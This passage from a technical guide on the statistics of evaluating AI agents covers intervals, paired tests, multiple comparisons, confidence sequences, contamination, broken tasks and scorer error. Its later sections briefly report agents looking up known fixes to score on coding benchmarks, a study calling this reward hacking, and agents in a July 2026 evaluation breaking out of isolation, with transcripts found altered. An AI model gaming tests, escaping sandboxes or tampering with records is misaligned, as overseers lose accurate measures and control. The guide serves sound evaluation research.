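The 1.0% limit is valid for the average failure rate over exactly these 30 tasks, even if their rates differ. At any given average, unequal rates make a record with no failures less likely, so they would strengthen the evidence against an average above 1.0%. For a specific task with no failures in ten attempts, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26%.

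A task population needs a different calculation. Let *A* be the chance that a randomly drawn task produces at least one severe failure in ten attempts. None of the 30 tasks did, and the chance of that is (1 − *A*)³⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

*A* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5%

On any task, the chance that one attempt fails is no higher than the chance that at least one of ten attempts fails. The average failure rate in a single attempt therefore can't exceed *A*, so 9.5% is also an upper limit for that rate.

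The cautious interval for pass@k from Singh and Singh rests on similar reasoning, and this limit likewise holds for any mixture of tasks.

Lowering the 9.5% limit with these data would require a further assumption. If the agent always made the severe error on 9.5% of tasks and never on the rest, a sample of 30 tasks would have a 5% chance of including none of the bad ones, however many attempts the agent made at each. One attempt per task would therefore have given the same limit. One attempt at each of 300 independently drawn tasks, with no severe errors, would have lowered it to 1.0%.

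Evaluators might reasonably make a less extreme assumption, such as a beta distribution of failure rates across tasks with an intraclass correlation of 0.5. The limit would then be about 3.4%. But a record with no failures provides no evidence about that correlation, so evaluators who report 3.4% need other data to justify it. If the 30 tasks came from only six families, the limit for a population of families would be 39%.

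Without such assumptions, evaluators would need to see no severe failures on about 3,000 separately drawn tasks to show that fewer than one attempt in 1,000 ends in a severe failure. When that is too expensive, it may be better to limit the harm, for example by requiring a person to approve large credits.

### Comparing two agents

When two agents attempt the same tasks, evaluators should compare them task by task. Let *d*ᵢ be the second agent's observed success rate on task *i* minus the first agent's. The difference between their overall scores is the average of these *M* differences, so

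paired standard error = √(Var(*d*)/*M*)

where

Var(*d*) = Var(*p̂*ₐ) + Var(*p̂*_b) − 2Cov(*p̂*ₐ, *p̂*_b)

The covariance is positive when the same tasks tend to be hard for both agents, and subtracting it removes the shared difficulty from the comparison. In Miller's example of two models whose success probabilities have a correlation of 0.5, pairing cuts the variance by a third if there is no chance variation between attempts. Chance variation makes the reduction smaller, because luck in one agent's attempts is unrelated to luck in the other's. For the same reason, results are paired by task, and there is no reason to match individual attempts unless they share something, such as a random seed.

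Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after reinforcement learning, and their comparison includes Thinkingbox's booking scenario. Li and colleagues describe this scenario as having 104 tasks that require 8.8 actions on average, under a 3,684-word policy document. The success rate rose by 0.093 ± 0.011, from 0.534 ± 0.033 to 0.627 ± 0.035, where "±" gives the standard error.

Combining the two separate standard errors without pairing gives √(0.033² + 0.035²), or 0.048, more than four times the published 0.011. Pairing could explain some of the reduction, but a check of the within-task variation suggests another cause. The published rates and standard errors imply that *q*, the average of *p*(1 − *p*), was about 0.143 before training and 0.112 after it. With 20 attempts per task, chance variation between attempts alone would give the gap a standard error of

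√((0.143/20 + 0.112/20) / 104) = 0.011

This accounts for the whole published figure, and the same calculation reproduces the standard errors for the other four scenarios. The 0.011 therefore doesn't include any variation between tasks in how much the training helped, although the effect clearly did vary. Observed success rates rose on 62 tasks, fell on 24 and stayed the same on 18. On 35 tasks, the approximate 95% interval for the change excluded zero, whereas chance alone would produce about five such tasks.

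The standard error of the gain applies only to these 104 tasks, while the standard errors of the two separate scores also include variation between tasks. For this fixed set, the 95% interval for the gain is about 7 to 11 percentage points. For a population of booking tasks, the standard error depends on how strongly the success probabilities before and after training are correlated, which cannot be determined from the published averages. A correlation of 0.8 would give a standard error of 0.024 and a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 points. The improvement probably extends to similar tasks, but the uncertainty about its size is much larger than "± 0.011".

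Evaluators with the task results can calculate the paired standard error directly from the spread of *d*ᵢ. If the tasks come in families, they should average the differences within each family first. Bowyer and colleagues found that the ordinary paired interval also had low coverage when there were few tasks, and in that case they recommend a Bayesian version that models the correlation between the two sets of results. The Bayesian version also gives the probability that one agent is better than the other, which an ordinary confidence interval can't provide.

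### McNemar's test

Sometimes the question is whether more tasks have become fully dependable. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues label a task "consistently solved" if every attempt succeeds, then compare the labels under two settings. If *b* tasks gained the label and *c* tasks lost it, McNemar's test uses

χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

Tasks whose label stayed the same do not affect the result. If nothing had really changed, gains and losses would be equally likely, and a χ² above 3.84 would occur about 5% of the time.

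The formula is an approximation that can be misleading when few tasks change. With 12 gains and four losses, it gives a *p*-value of 0.046, just below the usual 5% threshold. The exact calculation gives 0.077, the probability that 16 fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly. Evaluators should use the exact version when *b* + *c* is small.

The label also discards a lot of information. The second invented agent beats the first by ten percentage points, but it succeeds in only nine of ten attempts at each task in family A. No task gains or loses the label, so McNemar's test shows no change.

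Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to detect partial improvements. It ranks the changes in each task's number of successes by size and tests whether the increases outweigh the decreases. When they clarified the instructions for Kimi 2.5, nine more tasks gained the label than lost it, but the difference was not significant under McNemar's test. The Wilcoxon test detected an increase in successes, which averaged 0.14 per task over three attempts.

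The invented data contain five increases and no decreases, and the Wilcoxon test gives a *p*-value of 0.063. Both tests treat tasks as independent, so neither accounts for all five increases being in one family. They also measure the strength of evidence for a change, not the size of the change, so they should accompany an interval for the difference.

### Ranking many agents

Ten agents form 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce about two false differences on average. The studies by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues include 24 comparisons with two tests each, so about two of the 48 results could be significant by chance even if nothing had changed. About two-thirds of the 48 were significant, which is too many for chance to explain, but any single borderline result still deserves caution.

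The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. For 45 pairs, this widens each interval from 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate to about 3.26. The chance of even one false difference is then at most 5%, but real differences become harder to detect.

Fewer comparisons need a smaller correction. Comparing nine challengers with the agent already in use involves only nine pairs, and Dunnett's test is designed for this case and accounts for the shared baseline. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) used it with a mixed model to compare language models on yes-or-no questions about 200 research papers. Four of the language models did not differ significantly from the baseline, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. This does not prove that they were equally good, which would require intervals narrow enough to exclude any difference that matters.

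Evaluators screening many agents for a closer look may accept a few false leads. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false differences among those it reports. It sorts the *m* *p*-values from smallest to largest and gives each a threshold of 5% times its position divided by *m*. It then finds the last *p*-value at or below its threshold and reports that result and all those before it. Suppose five comparisons have *p*-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30. The thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the method reports the first three. Bonferroni's correction would report only the first.

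Either method requires deciding which comparisons to count. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to its main tests and reported uncorrected *p*-values for the remaining analyses, which it labelled exploratory. This division is sensible if researchers make it before they see the results.

A leaderboard can turn corrected comparisons into a range of ranks. If two of ten agents are clearly better than a given agent and three are clearly worse, that agent's rank is between third and seventh. The winner's score also tends to be too high. If ten equally good agents each have an independent standard error of two points, the highest score will be about three points too high on average. Testing the winner again on new attempts, and preferably on new tasks, removes this bias.

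### Stopping when the answer looks clear

Attempts are expensive, so evaluators may want to check the results as they arrive and stop once an interval supports a decision. Ordinary 95% intervals are unreliable for this because their 5% chance of missing the true value applies to a single planned check, and each further check adds another chance of a miss. If two agents are equally good and evaluators check at five evenly spaced points, the chance that at least one interval wrongly excludes a zero difference is about 14%. With 20 checks it is about 25%, and with unlimited checks it approaches 100%.

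Evaluators who plan only a few looks at the data can use a wider interval at each one. For five evenly spaced looks, multiplying the standard error by about 2.41 instead of 1.96 keeps the overall risk at 5%.

A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each new result, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. Evaluators can therefore check the results as often as they like and stop at any point, for any reason.

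The construction uses an imaginary gambler for every candidate success rate *m*. The gambler starts with $1 and bets on each new result *x*, which lies between 0 and 1. The result multiplies the gambler's money by

1 + λ(*x* − *m*)

where λ is a stake that the gambler chooses before seeing *x*, small enough that the money can never become negative. If *m* is the true rate, *x* − *m* averages zero, so the game is fair and the expected amount of money stays at $1. A theorem by the mathematician Jean Ville states that a gambler in such a game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. Evaluators discard *m* if its gambler gets that far. The confidence sequence consists of the rates that remain, and the true rate has at most a 5% chance of ever being among the discarded ones.

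For single successes and failures, one good betting strategy leads to a simple rule. After *s* successes in *n* independent attempts, discard *m* if

(*n* + 1) × C(*n*, *s*) × *m*ˢ(1 − *m*)ⁿ⁻ˢ ≤ 0.05

where C(*n*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* attempts from *n*. Suppose an agent makes one attempt at each of a stream of newly drawn tasks. After 31 successes in 40 tasks, the rule leaves 54% to 93%, compared with 62% to 88% for the Wilson interval. After 310 successes in 400 tasks, it leaves 70% to 84%, compared with 73% to 81%. The freedom to stop at any time thus makes the interval 50 to 80% wider here.

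Confidence sequences still need the right unit of analysis. With ten attempts per task, *x* should be the task's success rate, so the interval updates once per task. For a claim about a fixed set of tasks, *x* can be the average over one complete round of them.

Stopping rules can also bias the estimate itself. If evaluators repeat a task with a 50% chance of success until the first success, then divide successes by attempts, the estimate averages 69%. A confidence sequence keeps the interval valid but doesn't remove this bias. Singh and Singh raise a related concern about giving extra attempts to tasks that look hard. The number of attempts then depends on earlier outcomes, so the analysis has to account for the rule that assigned them.

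### Predicting the next attempts

An interval for a success rate expresses uncertainty about the long-run average. An operator who wants to know how many of the next 20 requests will succeed needs a prediction interval, which also accounts for chance variation in those 20 requests.

If π is the estimated success rate and each of *m* future requests is a fresh draw from the same task population, then

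variance of the number of successes = *m*π(1 − π) + *m*² × (standard error)²

The first term comes from chance in the future requests, and the second comes from uncertainty about the success rate. For the invented agent and 20 requests, the terms are 3.5 and 1.0. The prediction is 15.5 successes, with a 95% range of roughly 11 to 20. Knowing the success rate exactly would narrow this only to about 12 to 19, because most of the uncertainty comes from chance in the requests. For 200 requests, the range is about 132 to 178, and most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing the rate exactly.

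If a severe failure occurs in one attempt in 1,000, an agent that handles 1,000 independent requests has a 63% chance of causing at least one. A safety team should multiply its upper limit on the failure rate by the expected number of requests before deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

### Decisions and methods

| Decision | Method | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Describe an agent on one task | Wilson or Bayesian interval | Attempts are independent |
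| Describe an agent on a fixed set | Normal interval with the within-task standard error | The claim stops at these tasks |
| Describe an agent on a task population | *t* interval or bootstrap by task, or a Bayesian model with grouped attempts if tasks are few | Tasks are independent draws (otherwise use families) |
| Estimate many agents' success rates together | Generalized linear mixed model | Its assumptions fit the data |
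| Release an agent above a threshold | One-sided lower limit | The company sets the threshold and estimand in advance |
| Rule out a rare severe failure | Zero-failure limit, with the task as the unit for a task population | The sample contains many different tasks |
| Choose between two agents | Paired interval for the difference | Both attempt the same tasks |
| Check whether more tasks are consistently solved | Exact McNemar's test | Tasks are independent |
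| Compare several agents with one baseline | Dunnett's test | The baseline is chosen in advance |
| Rank or screen many agents | Paired differences with a Bonferroni or Benjamini–Hochberg correction | Evaluators list the comparisons in advance |
| Stop as soon as the answer is clear | Confidence sequence, or a few planned looks | Each update adds one independent unit |
| Plan for the next requests | Prediction interval | Requests come from the population tested |

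## Errors that more repetition leaves in place

The intervals described so far cover only random error, which changes from one repetition of an evaluation to the next. An estimate can also have bias, which is its average over many repetitions minus the true value of the estimand. A kitchen scale that adds 50 grams to everything has a bias of 50 grams, and weighing the same bag of flour 100 times won't reveal it.

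Bias and random error combine as

typical error = √(bias² + standard error²)

Suppose the invented agent's 77.5% is ten percentage points too high. With ten attempts per task, the fixed-set standard error is 1.5 points and the typical error is 10.1 points. Increasing to 100 attempts per task reduces the standard error to 0.5 points, but the typical error only to 10.0.

Whether an estimate is biased depends on what it is meant to estimate. The 77.5% is an unbiased estimate of how often the scorer passes this agent on these 40 tasks. It may be a badly biased estimate of how often the agent would do what a company's customers ask, because the customers send different requests, the agent had prior exposure to some of the answers, or the scorer makes mistakes.

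### Tasks that don't match the requests

Suppose requests like those in family A make up 25% of a company's work, requests like those in family B make up another 25%, and the other six families share the rest equally. Those six have an average success rate of 93.3%, so the rate for the company's requests is

(0.25 × 10%) + (0.25 × 50%) + (0.5 × 93.3%) = 61.7%

This calculation is called reweighting, and it estimates the deployment success rate. If *w*_f is a family's share of actual requests and *p̂*_f is the agent's success rate on that family, then

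fixed-set standard error = √(Σ *w*_f² × (standard error of *p̂*_f)²)

The standard error rises from 1.5 to 2.2 points here, mainly because the agent's results are least predictable in family B, which now counts for twice as much. The shares are usually estimates too. If the company estimated them by sorting 200 randomly chosen requests, the total standard error would be about 3.3 points, which is still much smaller than the bias of almost 16 points that the correction removes.

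Reweighting assumes that, within each family, the agent does as well on the company's requests as on the benchmark's. If the benchmark's requests are unusually clear, the estimate is still somewhat biased even with perfect weights.

It also can't account for types of requests that the benchmark lacks. Suppose a fifth of the company's customers ask about damaged luggage, which none of the 40 tasks involves, and the rest follow the mix above. The agent's overall rate is then 0.8 × 61.7% plus a fifth of its unknown rate on these requests, which puts it anywhere from 49.3% to 69.3%. More attempts at the existing tasks would not narrow that range.

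Both problems affect SWE-bench Verified. *SWE-Touch* (2026) randomly sampled 200 tasks from those that three models had all attempted to completion, and 101 of them came from one repository, Django, a framework for building websites. Someone with separate results for each repository could give Django less weight.

But some kinds of work are missing altogether. *RealSWE* (2026) describes how 93 developers reviewed 1,699 candidate tasks and removed those with vague descriptions or unsuitable tests, which left 500. This made the scoring fairer, but real users write vague requests. The remaining tasks are also small. According to *SWE-Touch*, the reference solutions change 13.3 lines of code on average, compared with 361 in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type.

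Other benchmarks cover some of the gaps. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues), from the data company Scale AI, tests agents on answering questions about code, writing tests and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). On the large refactoring tasks in *SWE-Bench ProMax*, the best model succeeded only 41.2% of the time, and nobody could have worked out that rate by reweighting results from bug fixes.

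The benchmark's conditions may be unrepresentative as well. Agents usually work alone in a test, whereas real users may change the code while an agent is working on it. When *SWE-Touch* inserted three such edits into each attempt, average scores fell by 4.9 points on 25 SWE-bench Pro tasks and by 3.4 points on 25 tasks from another benchmark, DeepSWE. Those samples are small. An ordinary evaluation leaves such edits out of every attempt, so repeating the attempts would not reveal their effect.

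### Leaked tasks and answers

A benchmark is contaminated when an agent can reach the right answers by some route other than the ability that the benchmark is supposed to measure. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish five routes:

- Direct: the tasks or answers, in any wording, are in the model's training data.
- Derivative: the training data include the documents behind the tasks, such as the published case reports that a private medical benchmark draws on.
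- Temporal: the task asks for a prediction, but the model's training data include the outcome.
- Distributional: the tasks are new but follow a pattern so common in training that the model can skip the intended reasoning.
- Acquired: the agent finds the answer during the attempt, for example on the web.

Keeping a benchmark private prevents only direct contamination. A model tested on private Django tasks may still know Django's code from training. This gives it an unfair advantage if the claim is about unfamiliar software, but not if the claim is about maintaining Django.

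Suppose the tasks in families G and H leaked, and the agent would succeed on fresh equivalents 60% of the time instead of 100%. Its clean success rate would then be 67.5%. With ten attempts per task, the fixed-set 95% interval is 77.5% plus or minus 2.9 points. With 100 attempts per task, it narrows to plus or minus 0.9 points. Neither interval contains the clean rate, and the evaluation with 100 attempts looks more convincing even though its estimate is also 10 points too high.

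Leaked tasks also make an agent look more consistent. An agent that works out a solution may take a wrong turn in some attempts, but one that remembers the solution can give it every time. In the invented data, the ten leaked tasks supply 25 of the 55.6 points of pass^5. If the agent had a 60% chance of success on each fresh equivalent, it would succeed five times in a row on only 7.8% of them, and its pass^5 would be 32.6%. The leak therefore adds ten points to the success rate and 23 to pass^5. (If the agent always succeeded on six of the ten fresh tasks and never on the other four, pass^5 would be 45.6%, so the exact effect depends on how the 60% arises.)

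### Testing a model's memory

The most direct evidence of contamination is that a model can recite the benchmark. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, partly for this reason. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5 questioned three models about each task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description for some tasks. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the task's description and fix, including line numbers.

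This is a vendor's own study, and GPT-5 had access to the correct fixes while asking the questions. OpenAI used a second model to check that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. The result shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how many points this added to their scores.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) avoids the risk of hints. It tested four base models, which are language models that haven't yet been trained to act as assistants or agents. Each model received a few solved examples and a test question, then kept writing after its answer. The paper counted a leak only if the model wrote out a different test question word for word, along with that question's answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base did this for 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and copied a spelling mistake from the original. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base did it for 9.1%.

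A word-for-word match is very strong evidence of exposure, but the lack of one is weak evidence against it, since a model may have learned from an answer it can't recite. These are also short questions, not agent tasks.

For agents, the same paper repeated a test by Schaeffer and Räuker on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Kimi K3.1 Pro worked on 63 tasks once each, and on nine of them it mentioned rules from the hidden tests that were not in its instructions or in anything it had read during the task. Its predecessor did so on one. One task asks for four-part harmony in the style of Bach and gives no vocal ranges, yet when the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, its list included all four ranges from the hidden test.

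A model that knows music could guess conventional ranges, and an automatic judge made these classifications. But Schaeffer and Räuker also found that Kimi K3.1 kept applying a hidden rule after they edited the task to contradict it, which is hard to explain as a good guess.

### Comparing old tasks with new ones

Another approach is to change the tasks and see whether scores fall. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compared scores on 89 DeepSWE tasks with scores on modified versions from MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or the starting code and updates the tests to match. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%. Chance variation between attempts would give each drop a standard error of at most about four points, so it is unlikely to explain either drop.

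The drops in score on modified tasks measure something closer to what users care about than tests of recitation do. They don't prove that the models trained on the tests, because the modified tasks may be harder. The models may also have learned the general style of such tasks rather than the tests themselves, which would be distributional contamination. According to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, DeepSWE's makers drew on private code to reduce the risk of contamination.

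Entirely new tasks raise the same doubt about difficulty. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) cites success rates of about 77% on SWE-bench and 36% on SWE-bench-Live, which its maintainers continually update. The comparison doesn't establish that the two sets are equally hard, so some or all of the 41-point gap could come from a difference in difficulty.

Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing tasks of similar difficulty from before and after a model's training cutoff, the date when its training data end. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can rediscover published scientific findings, did this with 40 tasks. An agent using o4-mini scored 64.6 on easy tasks from before the cutoff and 42.1 on later ones, but it did better on the later tasks when they were medium or hard. The paper reports no consistent advantage for older tasks, but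 with so few tasks, and spreads of more than 20 points either way in some groups, the comparison could easily miss a large effect.

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) uses training cutoffs to check CoDeC, a method that scores how far a model relies on memorised material. For six models, the median score was 5 to 15 points lower on editions of annual benchmarks that appeared after the cutoff than on earlier editions. This supports using CoDeC as a warning sign of contamination, but its points are on their own scale and can't be subtracted from a success rate.

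### Answers found during an attempt

An agent with internet access can find an answer that its model never saw in training. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study from the coding-tool company Cursor, Jain had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro tasks. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successes as the result of retrieving the known fix. The agent usually found the fix on the public web, and sometimes in the repository's history, which contained the later commit that fixed the bug.

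Cursor then removed that history and blocked nearly all internet access. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Opus 4.6, an older model, lost less than a point.

The transcript review shows how often an agent retrieved an answer, and the restricted test shows how much its score depended on doing so. Retrieved fixes account for about 55% of all of Opus 4.8's attempts, but blocking retrieval lowered its score by only 14 points. This suggests that the agent could probably have solved roughly three-quarters of those tasks without looking up the answer. Part of the 14-point drop may also come from losing legitimate uses of the internet, such as reading documentation.

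Cursor sells a competing product and prefers its own private benchmark, so an independent repetition would be valuable, though the study is more credible because Cursor's own model had the largest drop. Jain also notes that how often retrieval occurred depended on the prompt, and that Cursor used copies from before SWE-bench's maintainers removed future history from their files.

Because Opus 4.6's score barely changed on the same benchmark, the benchmark's developers can't certify it as clean for every agent. Angulo and colleagues conclude that evaluators must check for acquired contamination separately in every evaluation. They recommend isolating the agent from the internet and reviewing transcripts, but neither is foolproof. In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of their isolated environment, and investigators found that the transcripts had been altered.

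### Broken tasks

Some tasks reject correct solutions or accept incorrect ones, and repeating them reproduces the error. If a test requires a function name that isn't in the instructions, a capable agent may fail all ten of its attempts and appear to lack the skill.

One SWE-bench Verified task asks for support for a Python language feature, but its tests try to import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. Another task describes only one of the three bugs that the original programmers fixed together, but its tests check all three.

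Both come from the audit that OpenAI published in February 2026. Its engineers examined 138 of the 500 tasks, with at least six experienced engineers reviewing each one independently. OpenAI reports material problems in 59.4% of the audited tasks. Overly specific tests affected 35.5% of them, and tests for features that the task description didn't mention affected another 18.8%.

OpenAI audited only tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, so the 59.4% does not estimate the share of flawed tasks in the whole benchmark. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that the flawed tasks come to about 82, or 16.4% of all 500. The 362 tasks outside the audit may have problems too. In particular, an audit of tasks that a model fails is unlikely to find tests that pass wrong solutions, since those tasks look solved. When Brand and Denain reviewed the benchmark for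 Epoch AI in 2025, Epoch AI considered its error rate relatively low.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later audited it too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 of the flagged tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and this second review found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

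The percentages here are of the whole benchmark, but calculating them this way requires assuming that the 445 tasks the filter passed are sound. The audit also found errors in both directions. "Tests that check too little" was the engineers' most common choice for 9.4% of tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review.

Agents can pass some broken tasks. OpenAI puts the best score on SWE-bench Pro at 80.3%. If only 65.9% to 72.6% of the tasks are sound, the leading agent must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 8% to 14% of the benchmark. It may have benefited from lenient tests, guessed an unstated requirement or known the answer. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one it recalled an unstated requirement from the software's release notes. Broken tasks can therefore increase the advantage an agent gains from contamination,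 because an agent that has seen the solution knows what the tests require.

OpenAI conducted both audits, and its own models compete on the benchmarks it audited. It published enough about its selection and review for others to check the examples, but researchers without models on the leaderboard should repeat the work.

### What happened when researchers removed broken tasks

Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in the other 24. They also compared results on the full set with results on the 26 verified tasks. All agents had substantially higher success rates on the verified tasks, and nearly all had better safety scores and predictability, which includes how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results.

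An incorrect answer key can change an agent's measured predictability by making the agent look overconfident. For example, an agent may complete a booking correctly and report 95% confidence, but be marked as failing. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) warns that such errors can distort reliability measures more severely than they distort accuracy.

Removing the broken tasks did not reliably improve consistency or robustness. A good agent may fail every attempt at a task with a wrong answer key, which counts as a consistent result, so removing the task can lower the agent's measured consistency. Measured consistency would rise for agents whose results had varied on the broken tasks.

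### Correcting a rate for scorer error

Scorers can also make scattered mistakes, especially when the scorer is a language model. Evaluators can correct the overall rate if people check a sample of the scorer's verdicts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts a formula for this correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests.

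The formula uses two properties of the scorer. Sensitivity is the share of truly successful attempts that it passes, and specificity is the share of truly failed attempts that it rejects. The observed pass rate mixes correct passes with mistaken ones:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

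Suppose people check 100 successful and 100 failed attempts from a separate round of the invented evaluation, and find that the scorer passed 98 of the successes but rejected only 75 of the failures. Correcting the scorer's 77.5% success rate for these errors gives (0.775 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.75 − 1), or 71.9%.

The interval has to allow for uncertainty in the checks as well as in the attempts:

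variance = [*V* + (1 − θ)² × *b*(1 − *b*)/*m*₀ + θ² × *a*(1 − *a*)/*m*₁] / (*a* + *b* − 1)²

Here θ is the corrected rate, *a* is the sensitivity, *b* is the specificity, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the numbers of true successes and failures checked. *V* is the variance of the observed rate. Lee and colleagues calculate *V* with the formula for independent observations, so evaluators who repeat tasks should instead use a variance calculated for their own unit of analysis. For these 40 tasks, the standard error of the 71.9% is 3.0 points. It would still be 2.2 points with unlimited attempts and the same 200 checks, so adding checks would reduce it more than adding attempts.

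The checks should also cover many tasks, since 100 verdicts on the same refund dispute reveal little about the scorer's mistakes elsewhere.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the correction fails when its denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is close to 0, because dividing by a small number magnifies any error in the estimates. The denominator is 1 for a perfect scorer and 0 for one that does no better than chance. In a test on biology questions, one scorer's denominator was only 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's.

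That difference can mislead evaluators who compare agents using a single set of checks. Suppose two agents both have a true success rate of 70%, but the second agent's failures look more convincing. The scorer above passes 25% of the first agent's failed attempts and 40% of the second's. The second agent's observed rate is therefore 4.5 points higher, and applying the first agent's correction to both widens the gap to 6.2 points. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, a shared correction made the better model look clearly worse.

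Evaluators can avoid this by checking a sample from each agent. They can then use a method called PPI++, which starts from the human verdicts:

estimate = human pass rate in the sample + λ × (scorer's pass rate elsewhere − scorer's pass rate in the sample)

If people pass 70 of 100 randomly chosen attempts, and the scorer passes 78 of the same 100 and 77.5% of the rest, the estimate with λ = 1 is 70% + (77.5% − 78%) = 69.5%. Evaluators choose λ to minimise the estimate's variance, so a poor scorer gets little weight. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ performed better than the older formula when the scorer was weak or treated the two models differently.

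Neither correction removes this error from pass^k. If the scorer randomly rejected 2% of correct attempts, an agent that always succeeds would have an apparent pass^5 of only about 90%. Evaluators who need pass^k should recheck the tasks with mixed results or improve the scorer.

### Reducing the bias

New tasks are the most useful remedy when evaluators suspect a leak. If they replaced the ten tasks in families G and H with new equivalents and made five attempts at each, the success rate would have a fixed-set standard error of about 2.3 points. Those 50 attempts would remove a ten-point bias that 3,600 more attempts at the old tasks would leave unchanged. The new tasks need to be as difficult as the old ones and should include any kinds of request that the benchmark lacked.

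*TensorBench* (2026), a coding benchmark, acknowledges that its published tasks, tests and successful solutions could end up in future training data. Princeton University recommends benchmarks that generate new versions of their tasks, for example by renaming fields or reordering responses. This makes memorised details less useful, although an agent may still learn their shared template.

Evaluators can also keep tasks private and run the agents themselves. NIST has launched a programme of this kind, AITE, which tests AI models on data that developers can't see. Its first tasks involve analysing images, so it offers no evidence about agents yet. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST has warned against assuming that the early results predict performance across real-world uses. Private tasks can be as unrepresentative as public ones,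 and they are harder for outsiders to check for faults.

An audit should include a random sample of tasks, whether or not agents solved them. If reviewers found faults in five of 50 randomly chosen tasks, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of faulty tasks in the whole benchmark would be 4% to 21%. Reviewers can also inspect suspicious tasks, but should report those findings separately. When they find a fault, they should repair or remove the task for every agent.

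Evaluators can calculate how much a remaining bias might matter. Suppose they know that families G and H leaked but have no fresh tasks. They can recalculate the score with every leaked item marked wrong, as *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* does. The invented agent would then score 52.5%. Its clean rate must lie between 52.5% and 77.5% if no other tasks leaked and the fresh equivalents would be no easier. The lower figure can be very pessimistic. For example, marking Opus 4.8's retrieved fixes wrong would reduce its score to about 32%, but it scored 73.0% when Cursor blocked retrieval.

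Biases can also occur together, and their effects don't simply add up. For the company with many requests like those in families A and B, reweighting alone lowers the agent's rate by 15.8 points, and correcting for the leak alone lowers it by 10. Adding those reductions would give a rate of 51.7%, but making both corrections together gives 55.0%, because the company receives fewer requests like those in the leaked families. If the evaluators don't know how the agent would do on fresh versions of the leaked tasks, its success rate for this company could be anywhere from 45.0% to 61.7%, before accounting for random error. More attempts at the leaked tasks would not narrow that range, but attempts at a few fresh versions would.
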